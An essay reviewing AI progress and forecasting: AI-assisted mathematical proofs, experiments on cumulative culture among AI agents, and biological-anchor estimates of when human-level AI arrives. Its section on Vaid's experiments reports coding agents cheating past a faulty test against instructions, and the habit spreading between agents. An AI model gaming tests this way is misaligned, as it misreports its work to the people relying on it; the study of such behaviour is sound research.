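In 2025 Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of AI that would learn the way brains do, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Vinding's. People invented farming, science, computers and rockets with essentially the same brain, though none of these has much to do with life on the African savannah. Byrnes inferred that the brain, mostly in the cerebral cortex, uses a fairly simple but very powerful learning method. The method has to be simple enough for our genes to specify, and humans acquired their version in the short time since they split from chimpanzees.

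An AI with a comparable method could learn a new field as a person does, without developers preparing special training for it. Byrnes believed that language models lack such a method and would never become superintelligent. He expected researchers to find it through a different kind of AI. He thought that once that AI did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, done within two years at most. He did not think this would require the AI to improve itself.

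The history supports Byrnes on how general human learning is, but less on how fast it is. People with unmodified brains took about 12,000 years to get from the first farms to rockets, and billions of them contributed. A lone genius in any of those generations would have invented only a little of it. One reader asked whether someone who builds a company "from scratch" should also count the effort that went into the knowledge and institutions that make the company possible.

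Byrnes could answer that an AI would inherit this knowledge too. It could also think faster than a person and share what it learns with copies of itself. These are plausible reasons to expect an AI to be quicker than humanity was, but they are based on how computers work and on the overhang, not on evidence from the human brain.

Byrnes also claimed that language models get almost all their power from imitating human text. He wrote that imitation quickly gets them to what people already know, but that it is unclear how to make them much better after that. In the same essay, he used the Riemann hypothesis as an example of a problem no one had solved despite a million-dollar prize.

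### The mathematics of 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's language model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread out. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A day later, mathematicians certified both the statement and the proof in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

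Few people had expected this so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as a possible date for an AI-assisted proof. But AI had already made partial progress. The hypothesis is that certain zeros of a function lie exactly on a particular line, and mathematicians already knew that these zeros lie less than 1/2 away from it. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions an earlier AI proof that reduced the distance to at most 3/8.

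Alpöge worked on the Riemann proof with Claude for months, so it doesn't clearly show what a language model can do by itself. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, argues that current AI could not have produced the proof without such an exceptional mathematician. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) summarises Alpöge's account, in which he guided the search to a setting where two ideas might work together and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

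Human guidance explains much less of what OpenAI released in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a Quanta article that counted 377 results, most of them from a single prompt. Other counts range from 372 to 706.

OpenAI's work on matrix multiplication is also hard to explain as imitation. Multiplying two tables of numbers with *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ steps by the obvious method. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) describes how people lowered the exponent from 3 to about 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. Many researchers expected the lowest possible exponent to be 2. In autumn 2026, OpenAI's models proved that it is exactly 9/4, or 2.25. A system that could only repeat what experts had written would probably have favoured 2.

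The proof that no method can do better is by contradiction. A better method could be used to compress certain networks of simple calculations repeatedly, until they were smaller than a separate theorem allows.

It is harder to say whether these proofs contain new ideas or clever combinations of old ones. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta, as saying that the Riemann argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. We would expect this if the overhang argument is right, since few people could know all of that well. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes another possible sign of an overhang. On 23 November, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released proofs of a conjecture from the 1970s about how much arithmetic certain calculations need. Perhaps the necessary ingredients were already in the literature, and any system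 that was good enough could have put them together.

Another proof seems to go beyond combination. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, under which good approximate answers to many problems are as hard to find as exact ones. The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years, said that OpenAI's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and called it "alien craziness" (quoted in Aaronson 2026, *The Mathocalypse*).

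Even an AI proof made entirely of known ideas would be evidence that AI can go beyond existing knowledge, because human inventors also combine ideas that others have left them, and culture is cumulative largely because they do. Byrnes's 2025 claim was therefore wrong about mathematics.

It could still be right about other fields. Mathematics is unusual because a computer can check whether a proof is correct, so developers can reward a model for a correct proof that no human has written. One of Byrnes's readers made this point in 2025, adding that the economy and nature can also supply such tests. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's view that the methods should work for "anything you can definitely test", including AI research. Williams thinks the ability might not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, and that a model might prove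 famous theorems yet struggle to plan a wedding.

Byrnes also argues, more narrowly, that a system can't learn how to keep learning just by imitating people who can (*You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, March 2026). He allows that developers might build a language model that keeps learning, but says the learning would then come from the code that gathers new data and retrains the model. The mathematics doesn't contradict this, but it makes the claim less important for forecasting, since a model can apparently exceed human knowledge in a field without meeting Byrnes's standard for learning.

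The work on matrix multiplication also looks like a small case of cumulative culture involving both AI and people. OpenAI reported an exponent below 2.258 in late September and one of 2.25, or 9/4, on 2 October. Human researchers found their own proofs of the 2.25 result and extended it. By the end of October, one of them had written *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026). Three of the researchers also showed that this kind of argument could not get below 9/4, and on 24 November OpenAI released a proof that no other kind of argument could get below it either.

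People are finding other results much harder to absorb. Moshkovitz told Aaronson that the Unique Games paper was impossible to read without AI help, and written versions of the Riemann proof run to more than 250,000 pages. This partly matches what Vinding expected, because people know exactly what the theorems mean, whereas no chimpanzee understands human science. But for now, people often don't know why the theorems are true.

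### Fast for evolution, slow for people

Matthew Barnett argued, when GPT-2 was a recent model, that the cause of human success affects how suddenly AI is likely to improve. If humans succeeded because a change in the brain made individuals more inventive, a similar change to an AI could make it improve suddenly. If they succeeded by accumulating culture, their power built up over tens of thousands of years. Barnett thought the one sharp step was from absorbing no culture to absorbing some, and that AI had passed it because GPT-2 could absorb some human culture.

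A critic answered that brains had changed even more slowly than culture, so slowness could not distinguish the two explanations. The critic added that the ability to learn from culture had also appeared quickly by evolutionary standards, and that if a small change in the brain can produce a sudden gain in inventiveness, one could also produce a sudden gain in learning from others. Barnett replied that the power came from culture, whatever had made culture possible. He then asked whether the critic meant that AI could develop its own culture much faster than humans had.

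The dispute depends on whether AI already has what culture gave humans. The archaeological timeline shows that technology developed quickly by evolutionary standards but slowly for the people living through it. An AI that accumulated knowledge at the human pace would give everyone centuries to adjust. At 100 times the average human pace since farming began, 12,000 years of progress would take 120 years. At 1,000 times it would take 12 years, and at 10,000 times a little over one. People now learn much faster than the first farmers did, so the recent pace is harder to beat, but an AI that learned at 100 times the average pace since 1776 would still repeat the whole industrial era in two and a half years.

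Cultural accumulation can therefore proceed in small steps and still happen very quickly. How quickly depends partly on the field. People took 55 years to lower the exponent of matrix multiplication from 2.81 to 2.371, and OpenAI then published the exact answer within about two months of its first improvement. Mathematicians can test an idea by thinking or computing, but a plant breeder has to wait for a new variety of wheat to grow.

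## Experiments on knowledge passed between AI agents

How quickly AI accumulates knowledge also depends on how much of what one system learns reaches the next. An AI agent is a model that takes actions, such as running code or editing files, instead of only answering questions. It can inherit from another agent in several ways:

| What passes on | Nearest human counterpart | What gets lost |
|---|---|---|
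| A copy of the trained weights (the model's parameters) | None | Nothing that the weights contain |
| Training on another system's output | Practising from a teacher's worked examples | Anything the output doesn't show, and often rare cases |
| A complete record of what an agent saw and did | A diary too detailed for anyone to keep | The reasoning behind the actions, unless the record includes it |
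| A written note | A letter to one's successor | Whatever the writer leaves out |
| Shared files and tools | A library or workshop | Little, but later agents may not find or understand them |

Copying a model's weights passes on what it learned in training, as if a baby could be born with a physicist's education. But a thousand copies contain no more knowledge than the original. Copying also misses what an agent has learned while working, which is usually in the text in the model's context, not in its weights.

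Training on output is less exact. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence*, Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a model trained naively on its own output tends to lose the rare cases, which leaves less for later training to build on. They also wrote that groups of AI agents still failed to build one innovation on another. Later experiments have had more mixed results.

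### Learning after release

Most AI systems do not change their weights while people use them. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that developers adjust a leading model's weights in large steps before release and then freeze them, so telling the model that it did a good job does not change its weights. If every conversation did change them, malicious users could teach the model racism, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget some of its training.

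AI agents still normally had fixed weights in 2026. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of agents, reports that most agents in real-world use do not update their parameters. The OpenAI and Anthropic models tested in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, November 2026) also had fixed weights.

Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* describes systems that improve in other ways, by storing memories or revising their own instructions, as well as some that do update their weights. But many systems only accumulate logs and documents, and are often no better after 500 days than they were on the first day.

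Researchers are working on combining these methods. *Learning, Fast and Slow*, a paper from the 2026 machine learning conference ICML, describes a method that quickly adapts the text a model works from and changes the model's weights more slowly. On reasoning tasks, it needed as little as a third of the data needed by a method that changed only the weights, and the model lost less of its earlier knowledge.

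Continued learning would make safety testing harder. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* gives the example of a coding assistant whose developers freeze its weights, test it and then release it. If the assistant kept learning from its users, it could drift away from the version the developers tested.

### Models that check each other's work

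In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) trained successive generations of agents on simple tasks, such as finding a short route between cities. The agents learned both by trial and error and by watching the previous generation. They did better than agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime, although in one version the researchers' program chose which agent the newcomers watched.

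Zhuang (2025), in *The Ratchet Effect in Silico*, built a loop of this kind for language models. Four small models, with one to four billion parameters each, worked through repeated rounds:

1. A generator produces problems near the limit of what the group can solve.
2. Each model writes its own solutions.
3. All the other models check each solution, and one objection is enough to discard it.
4. The models rank the remaining solutions for qualities such as clarity, and the best go into a shared memory.
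5. Once 1,024 checked solutions have built up, the models train on them.

Zhuang tested the models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of graduate-level science questions. Their average scores rose by 8.8 to 18.9 percentage points. The gains were 2.9 to 6.5 points larger than those from the best of six existing methods for improving a model without such a group.

Zhuang also removed parts of the system one at a time. These are the average scores across the four models and four tests:

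| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original models | 41.5% |
| Full system | 54.8% |
| Without the shared memory | 49.6% |
| Without ranking for clarity | 47.8% |
| Without training on the solutions | 45.5% |
| Without checking by the other models | 37.8% |

Social learning helped the models only when something filtered out errors. Without that filter, they ended up worse than they started, presumably because they learned each other's mistakes. A mixed group also improved faster than groups of similar-sized models, possibly because different models make different mistakes and can catch each other's.

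Some of the improvement could come from weak models learning what stronger ones already knew. This can't easily explain all of it, because the strongest model also gained 8.8 points, 5 more than it did with the best rival method. But some of the gains are small in absolute terms. Zhuang reports that the weakest model improved by 63% on AIME24, a difficult mathematics exam, but its score only rose from 3.0% to 4.9%, or about half a question on a 30-question exam.

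### Societies that leave notes

Zhuang's models could not choose how to check or store their solutions. In *TerraLingua*, researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin gave agents much more freedom. They put 20 agents, all using the same language model, on a grid of 50 by 50 squares. The agents had to find food, and could share energy, steal it or use it to produce offspring. Each agent lived for at most 100 time steps, and a run lasted up to 3,000. Agents could also leave written notes for others to read, edit, carry away or destroy.

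Notes often built on earlier notes. In one run, agents first recorded their meetings and proposed working together. Later notes contained a protocol for sharing energy, and then a master plan based on other agents' maps of food.

The researchers ran eight versions of this world five times each. Six of them show how much the conditions mattered:

| Version | Average run, in time steps | Notes per agent |
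|---|---|---|
| Standard, with scarce food and readable notes | 1,671 | 5.3 |
| Agents cannot read existing notes | 2,251 | 3.3 |
| Instructions give only the physical rules | 1,590 | 2.3 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 |
| Agents see their last 20 time steps instead of one | 755 | 2.8 |
| Plentiful food, and agents see their last 20 time steps | 419 | 3.7 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote so many notes that they neglected to eat and reproduce, and their societies soon died out. When agents could not read existing notes, they kept writing new ones but rarely built on old ones. *TerraLingua* concludes that culture accumulates only when the population survives, the notes stay readable, the agents do not have too much to process, and their instructions balance creativity with survival.

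The evidence for parts of this conclusion is weak. Another language model traced which notes descended from which, and the longest line averaged 175 notes in the standard version, against 102 in the version with plentiful food. But the standard runs lasted four times as long, so the lines grew more than twice as fast per time step where food was plentiful. The standard runs had a larger share of their notes far along these lines, which is better evidence that agents there built on earlier work more consistently.

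A long series of notes is also not evidence that the later ones are better. Societies lasted longest when their agents could not read notes, possibly because the agents had less to process. Reading notes may have helped agents cooperate, since altruistic acts were much less common without it, but there is no sign that it helped their societies survive.

### What a chain of agents loses

In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) directly measured the loss from written notes, using 56 small text games Liu built with hidden rules. In one game, two of the four lamps show how to set the two dials, one of the two buttons starts a timed operation, and the other completes it. The game ends if the agent takes too long. None of this is explained on the screen.

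Liu compared one agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything with a chain of eight agents that each played once and left the next a note of at most 300 characters. The starting situation changed every time, so the agents had to pass on the rules and not just a list of moves. Every model averaged at least 4.6 out of 5 when given a note that the designer had written within the limit, so 300 characters was enough to convey the rules.

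The table gives average scores over the last four games. The share lost is the single agent's score minus the chain's score, divided by the single agent's score minus the score of an agent with no knowledge.

| Model | Single agent | Chain | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-astra | 4.57 | 4.12 | 19% |
| gpt-6.1-sol | 4.41 | 3.77 | 26% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 3.07 | 2.40 | 40% |
| gpt-5.6-luna | 2.52 | 1.94 | 48% |
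| gpt-6-luna | 2.13 | 1.87 | 30% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 2.22 | 1.79 | 39% |

For four of the six models, the eighth agent in the chain did about as well as the single agent had done by its fourth game. For the other two, gpt-5.6-luna and deepseek-v4.1-flash, the eighth agent matched the single agent's second or third game.

To find out why, Liu ran two more kinds of chain. In one, each new agent received the complete record of all earlier games. In the other, it received only a 300-character note, but the writer of the note could consult the complete record. On the ten games where gpt-6.1-sol's chains lost most, the average scores were:

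| What the next agent receives | Score |
|---|---|
| A note based on the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| A note based on the complete record | 3.47 |
| The complete record | 4.29 |
| Nothing new, because the same agent continues | 4.24 |

Changing the agent barely affected the score. Shortening the record to a note a single time lowered the score by 0.82 points, and basing each note on the previous one lowered it by another 1.82. These were the worst cases, but the pattern holds more widely. Across all 56 games, letting gpt-6.1-sol's note-writers consult the complete record recovered 0.39 of the 0.64 points lost.

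Agents leave out observations that mean little on their own, even when together they might reveal a rule. Suppose one agent sees a lamp blink before a game ends, and another sees the same lamp dim before a success. If neither mentions what it saw, no later agent can compare the two observations. Asking agents to write more careful notes did little to help. Longer notes helped much more, probably because they had room for observations that no agent understood yet.

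The loss also depends on how hard the game is. The single gpt-6.1-sol agent solved 13 of the games within its first two attempts, and on these the chain lost 0.03 points. On the 23 games that the single agent solved after the fourth attempt or never, the chain lost 1.01 points. Weaker models lost the most on easier games. Better models may therefore still lose knowledge at handovers, but on harder problems.

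Liu contrasts these results with an earlier experiment in which chains of eight people left each other messages about unfamiliar video games. The chains learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. However, each person in a chain had two attempts, and the next person could reuse the same route through the game. Nobody has tried Liu's games on people, so we can't conclude that people are better than AI agents at handing over knowledge.

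### Which facts survive

The agents in Liu's games had to discover the facts before passing them on. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) tested what happens when the first agent is given the facts. They gave Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash a 195-word news article about a plan to renovate libraries and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. That agent did the same, and so on for 100 messages. The researchers repeated the whole chain 100 times.

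On average, 8.8 of the 26 tracked details survived. Nearly all the loss happened in the first 20 messages, at an average rate of about 5% of the remaining details per message. If that rate had continued, fewer than one detail would have survived on average. Instead, the messages settled into a short version of about 50 words that later agents copied almost unchanged. How accurately a model copies a message therefore depends on the content, and a message that has already lost details is easier to copy.

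The name of the city always survived, but quotations, percentages and expressions of doubt usually disappeared within a few messages. In a separate test, texts that began with very different levels of confidence all ended up with a moderate level. Human readers found the final messages more credible than the originals but remembered fewer facts from them.

The researchers asked for only the important parts, so some of this loss followed from their instructions. It could still make knowledge harder to accumulate, because an agent that inherits a claim without the evidence or the doubts can't easily tell whether to build on it.

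### Bad habits spread too

Agents can also learn from each other to cheat. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents had to write programs that passed a set of tests, but one test was wrong, so no correct program could pass them all. The agents had instructions to report the problem and not to write code just to get past that test.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 (34%) of the 172 agents that then saw the record also cheated.

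Vaid suggests two reasons. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and the cheat also shows them how to pass a test that honest work can't. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so they were picking up an idea and not just copying text.

Cheating also spread through networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. The overall share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% when honest agents posted warnings.

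The habit didn't spread to every model or last in every setting. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When gpt-5.6-luna agents moved to a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of those that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not. But when a new agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Passing on only notes may therefore lose some bad habits along with useful knowledge.

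### Do AI agents have cumulative culture?

Some AI agents meet Mesoudi and Thornton's core criteria, as homing pigeons do. Zhuang's models learned from each other, improved their scores and repeated the process. Liu's chains also qualify, because their average scores were still rising at the eighth agent. The societies in *TerraLingua* are a weaker case, since nobody showed that later notes worked better than earlier ones.

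None of these experiments passes the stricter test, which requires a result that no individual could invent alone. In Liu's games, one agent with a complete memory does better than the chain. Zhuang's models answered standard benchmark questions whose answers people already knew. The test is also hard to apply to AI, because it is based on what an individual could invent in one lifetime, and developers can run an AI for as long as they like.

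Much of the improvement comes from scaffolding, meaning the memory, checks and procedures that designers build around the models. Among Zhuang's small models, joining the group raised scores by up to 18.9 points, almost as much as the 20.2 points that separated the strongest original model from the weakest. In Liu's games, the choice of model mattered more. The best model's chain outscored the worst model's by 2.3 points, while replacing a chain with a single agent raised the score by at most 0.67 points.

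People depend on schools and libraries too, but they also invented them. The agents in *TerraLingua* came closest to inventing such institutions when they wrote their own protocols, although the designers had decided that notes would last and that agents could edit them.

Better scaffolding could also produce a fairly sudden gain without a better model. On Liu's hardest cases for gpt-6.1-sol, letting the note-writers see the complete record more than doubled the score. This is a small example of an overhang, since the model could already use the record.

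None of the experiments shows a threshold. Zhuang's group saw average scores rise steadily. *TerraLingua* mostly switched conditions on or off, so it could not have shown whether a small change had a large effect.

Liu's figures allow a rough calculation. In gpt-6.1-sol's chains, 89% of the facts stated correctly in one note were also correct in the next, so by the chain-length formula a correct fact would last about nine notes. Of the facts missing from one note, 14% appeared in the next. Gains and losses balance when a note contains 0.14/(0.14 + 0.11), or 56%, of the facts, which is close to the 50% at which Liu's notes levelled off. If 95% of correct facts survived each handover instead, the balance would rise to 74%, a useful improvement, but the notes would still level off.

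Liu's games could hardly show runaway growth, because each has only five to eight facts to discover. To look for a threshold, researchers would need a field in which each discovery makes others easier. AI research is one such field, and AI systems now do some of it. Researchers could then improve the handovers between agents in small steps and see whether knowledge levels off each time or, at some point, keeps growing.

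## Evolution as evidence of how hard human-level AI is to build

Evolution produced human-level intelligence without planning, and some forecasters use this to estimate when engineers will produce it. *How special are human brains among animal brains?* (Zhu, 2020) examines whether human brains are essentially more complex than those of other animals or do the same things on a larger scale. Zhu treats the answer as a background variable in forecasting AGI.

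If human brains are scaled-up animal brains, developers mainly need more computing power, and people can estimate when developers will have enough. If human brains contain a rare innovation, developers also need to discover it or find a substitute. That could take one year or fifty, and people can't predict when it will happen by extrapolating a trend.

Zhu thought that human abilities jumped when people mastered language, which lets individuals think arbitrarily complex thoughts and a species accumulate insights. One piece of evidence is the memoir of Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind from infancy and began learning language at six. Keller wrote that she did not know she existed until she learned the words "I" and "me". Her account suggests that learning language can greatly change how a person thinks, even with the same brain. But she had a human brain that was ready to learn language,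 so we can't infer from her case whether a chimpanzee lacks only language or also the ability to learn it.

### Animals as a yardstick

In a podcast interview, Paul Christiano suggested comparing AI with what evolution achieved at each level of computing power. He described a scale from insects through small fish, lizards, rats, crows and primates to humans, with roughly ten times as much computing power at each step. If we knew which animal an AI system matched, we could estimate how long developers would need to reach human level.

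Neuron counts are a rough substitute for computing power:

| Animal | Neurons | Human neurons for each one |
|---|---|---|
| Honeybee | 1 million | 86,000 |
| Frog | 16 million | 5,400 |
| Pigeon | 310 million | 280 |
| Dog | 2.25 billion | 38 |
| Brown bear | 9.6 billion | 9 |
| Chimpanzee | 28 billion | 3 |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 |
| African elephant | 257 billion | 0.3 |

If the number of neurons were all that mattered, developers who tripled it every year would go from a honeybee to a human in about ten years, and from a chimpanzee to a human in one.

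Elephants don't fit a ranking of intelligence by neuron count, because they have more neurons than humans. Counting only neurons in the cortex puts humans far above elephants, but it also puts some pilot whales above humans. Brown bears have four times as many neurons as dogs, and nobody has shown that they are much cleverer. If we choose a measure because it puts humans on top, the resulting ranking can't be evidence that the measure is right.

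It is also hard to place an AI on the ladder. Rohin Shah and Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, have defined a dog-level AI as one that would do about as well as a dog if it replaced the brain in a dog's body. Such a system might still be superhuman at other things, just as a chess program that would be useless in a dog's body beats every human at chess.

Forecasters have used the brain as a benchmark for decades, but their predicted dates for AGI have varied widely. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

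### Counting evolution's computation

The most detailed forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra tried to estimate how much computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations), developers would need to train a transformative AI with the methods of 2020. She used six biological reference points, or anchors, and gave each a weight.

Two of the anchors correspond closely to the two answers to Zhu's question. Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* explains that the lifetime anchor is the computation one human brain performs while it matures, and the evolution anchor is all the computation since the first neurons. The lifetime anchor makes sense if developers can skip evolution's long search for a good brain design, and the evolution anchor makes sense if they have to repeat it.

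Cotra's central estimate for a human brain is about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so growing up takes roughly 10²⁴ operations. *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (2022) quotes her calculation for evolution:

1. The average ancestor was tiny and computed about as much as a nematode, a small worm.
2. About 10²¹ of these ancestors were alive at any time, and together they performed about 10²⁵ operations per second.
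3. Evolution has had about a billion years since the first neurons, which Cotra rounds to 10¹⁶ seconds.
4. The total is 10²⁵ × 10¹⁶, or 10⁴¹ operations.

The evolution anchor is therefore about 10¹⁷ times the lifetime anchor. Cotra put most weight on three anchors in between, which assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain. Their medians range from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations, depending mainly on how long the network must act before it gets feedback. A network that can learn from a few seconds of work needs much less computation than one that must carry out a project lasting years.

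The figure of 10⁴¹ is very uncertain. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, instead multiplied 10¹⁹ insects by 10⁵ neurons each, then by ten to include other animals, to get 10²⁵ neurons. They calculated that simulating a billion years of their activity in one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, depending largely on how much detail each simulated neuron needs. The total for the year would be between 3 × 10³⁸ and 3 × 10⁵¹ operations, so the highest estimate is ten trillion times the lowest.

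In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt looked for an upper limit by estimating how much energy the Earth has received from the sun. If living things had turned all of it into computation as efficiently as a human brain does, the total would be about 6 × 10⁴⁰ operations, or 2 × 10⁴⁰ at the efficiency of a whole human body. Both are slightly below Cotra's figure.

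Shulman and Bostrom argue that engineers could do the same search with far less computation. Much of evolution involved things unrelated to intelligence, such as the contest between parasites and immune systems, and mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring. They say the saving could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and that they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. But evolution took place in a physically realistic world, and simulating that world could take more computation than simulating the animals. Shulman and Bostrom think an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning would probably work better than a copy of nature.

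### How the brain-based forecasts have fared

Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s, which now looks far too late. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander attributes the error mainly to her estimate of growth in effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it has grown about 10.7-fold a year because algorithms improved much faster than she had assumed.

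A simplified calculation shows how much this matters. Developers trained GPT-3 in 2020 with about 10²³ operations. The table gives the time from then until effective computing power reaches each anchor, if growth stays constant:

| Anchor | Operations | At 3.6-fold a year | At 10.7-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁴ | 2 years | 1 year |
| Lowest neural network median | 10³¹ | 14 years | 8 years |
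| Highest neural network median | 10³⁸ | 27 years | 15 years |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 32 years | 17 years |

The last figure in the right-hand column is optimistic. The 10.7-fold growth includes a 3.6-fold annual increase in physical computing, which over 17 years would multiply the world's largest training runs by about three billion.

At the faster rate, developers in late 2026 would have the equivalent of about 10³⁰ operations in 2020 terms. That is roughly one 100-billionth of the evolution anchor, yet AI systems already produce original mathematics and write most of the code at leading laboratories. Developers did not have to repeat evolution's whole search to get this far, whatever abilities AI systems still lack.

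People disagree about what went wrong with Cotra's forecast. Scott Alexander notes in Astral Codex Ten that when another forecaster put the measured growth rates into a later version of her model, the median moved to 2030. On this view, the approach was sound and one input was bad. Alexander also argues that the extreme anchors roughly cancel out, so removing them would barely change the result.

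*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that the evolution anchor should have made everyone suspicious of the whole method. Nematodes account for more than 90% of the anchor's computation, and worm cognition has no obvious bearing on how humans evolved. An economist who gave some weight to the Second Coming and some to an alien landing would not earn our trust just because the two errors offset each other. This objection is persuasive against the evolution anchor, but less so against the neural network anchors, which don't rely on estimates of nematode computation.

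Yudkowsky had a different reason for arguing that the forecast was too late. He expected researchers to find better methods sooner if existing ones were going to take until the 2050s. Alexander thinks existing methods worked sooner than forecast. *Contra Alexander* gives more credit to a change in method that lets models use more computation on each question before they answer. Either way, the discoveries AI needed between 2020 and 2026 did not take long.

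### Planets where nobody evolved

The evolution anchor would fail even as an upper limit if human intelligence evolved on Earth only through extraordinary luck. Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers argued that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to do the same before long. Shulman and Bostrom point out that this argument assumes the blind process usually succeeds.

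They compare a universe where human-level intelligence evolves on most planets that have life with one where it evolves on only one such planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰. In either universe, every civilisation will find that evolution produced its ancestors, so people who know only that they exist can't tell from this how likely intelligence was to evolve.

How much this weakens the argument depends on how we should reason about our own existence, which philosophers have not settled. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate two rules for this reasoning with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You wake up in one of the first ten rooms.

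Under the self-sampling assumption, you reason as if you were a random person among those who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% of people are if it landed tails, so learning that you are in one of those rooms makes heads 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you also favour possibilities with more people in them. Tails creates 100 times as many people, so it starts out 100 times as likely as heads, and the two effects cancel.

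The self-indication assumption strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, because a universe where it does contains vastly more observers. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that someone who accepts the assumption should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that intelligence is not extremely hard to evolve, even if all other evidence favoured the opposite view by a trillion trillion to one. They acknowledge that many people will find this objectionable.

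Under the self-sampling assumption alone, our existence gives us no evidence about how likely intelligence is to evolve, but the rest of biology still can. For example, observers could have existed even if bats had never evolved echolocation, so its presence on Earth is ordinary evidence that it evolves fairly easily. We should therefore look for intelligence in animals that are not our ancestors.

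### Crows and octopuses

The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses still evolved large nervous systems and good memories, and they use tools. The line leading to crows split from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Apes are also cleverer than most animals, but they inherited much of their ability from ancestors they share with humans, so crows and octopuses are better evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve.

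If evolving a clever animal from a simple worm took extraordinary luck, we would expect to find clever animals only in our own lineage. Finding them in several lineages makes that hypothesis much less likely. Observer selection can't explain this, because we would exist whether or not crows had also become clever.

Shulman and Bostrom describe limits to this evidence. All these animals inherited neurons from the same ancestor, and the evolution of neurons may have been the unlikely step. The common ancestor might also have had some less visible advantage. For example, eyes evolved separately in many animals, but they all use opsins, light-sensitive proteins that the common ancestor already had. And a crow's brain may work in a way that can't be extended to human-level thought, just as a chess program can't be extended to write novels.

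The cases also include no species with human-level technology. They make a rare innovation between worms and crows unlikely, but they provide little evidence about whether there was one between crows or apes and humans.

### Why only one species has technology

The first species to develop advanced technology may prevent others from developing it, so the fact that such technology has evolved only once does not necessarily show that it is hard to evolve. Humans have caused mass extinctions and occupy the niche that another toolmaking species would need. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) describes this as pulling up the ladder.

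Even without interference, a second technological species would probably not have had time to appear. Suppose such a species evolves somewhere on Earth once every ten million years on average. Our ancestors' tools became complex about 600,000 years ago, so the chance of another independent origin since then would be about 6%. If the average wait were a billion years, the chance would be 0.06%. We should expect to see only one technological species at either rate, so seeing only one barely helps us tell which rate is right.

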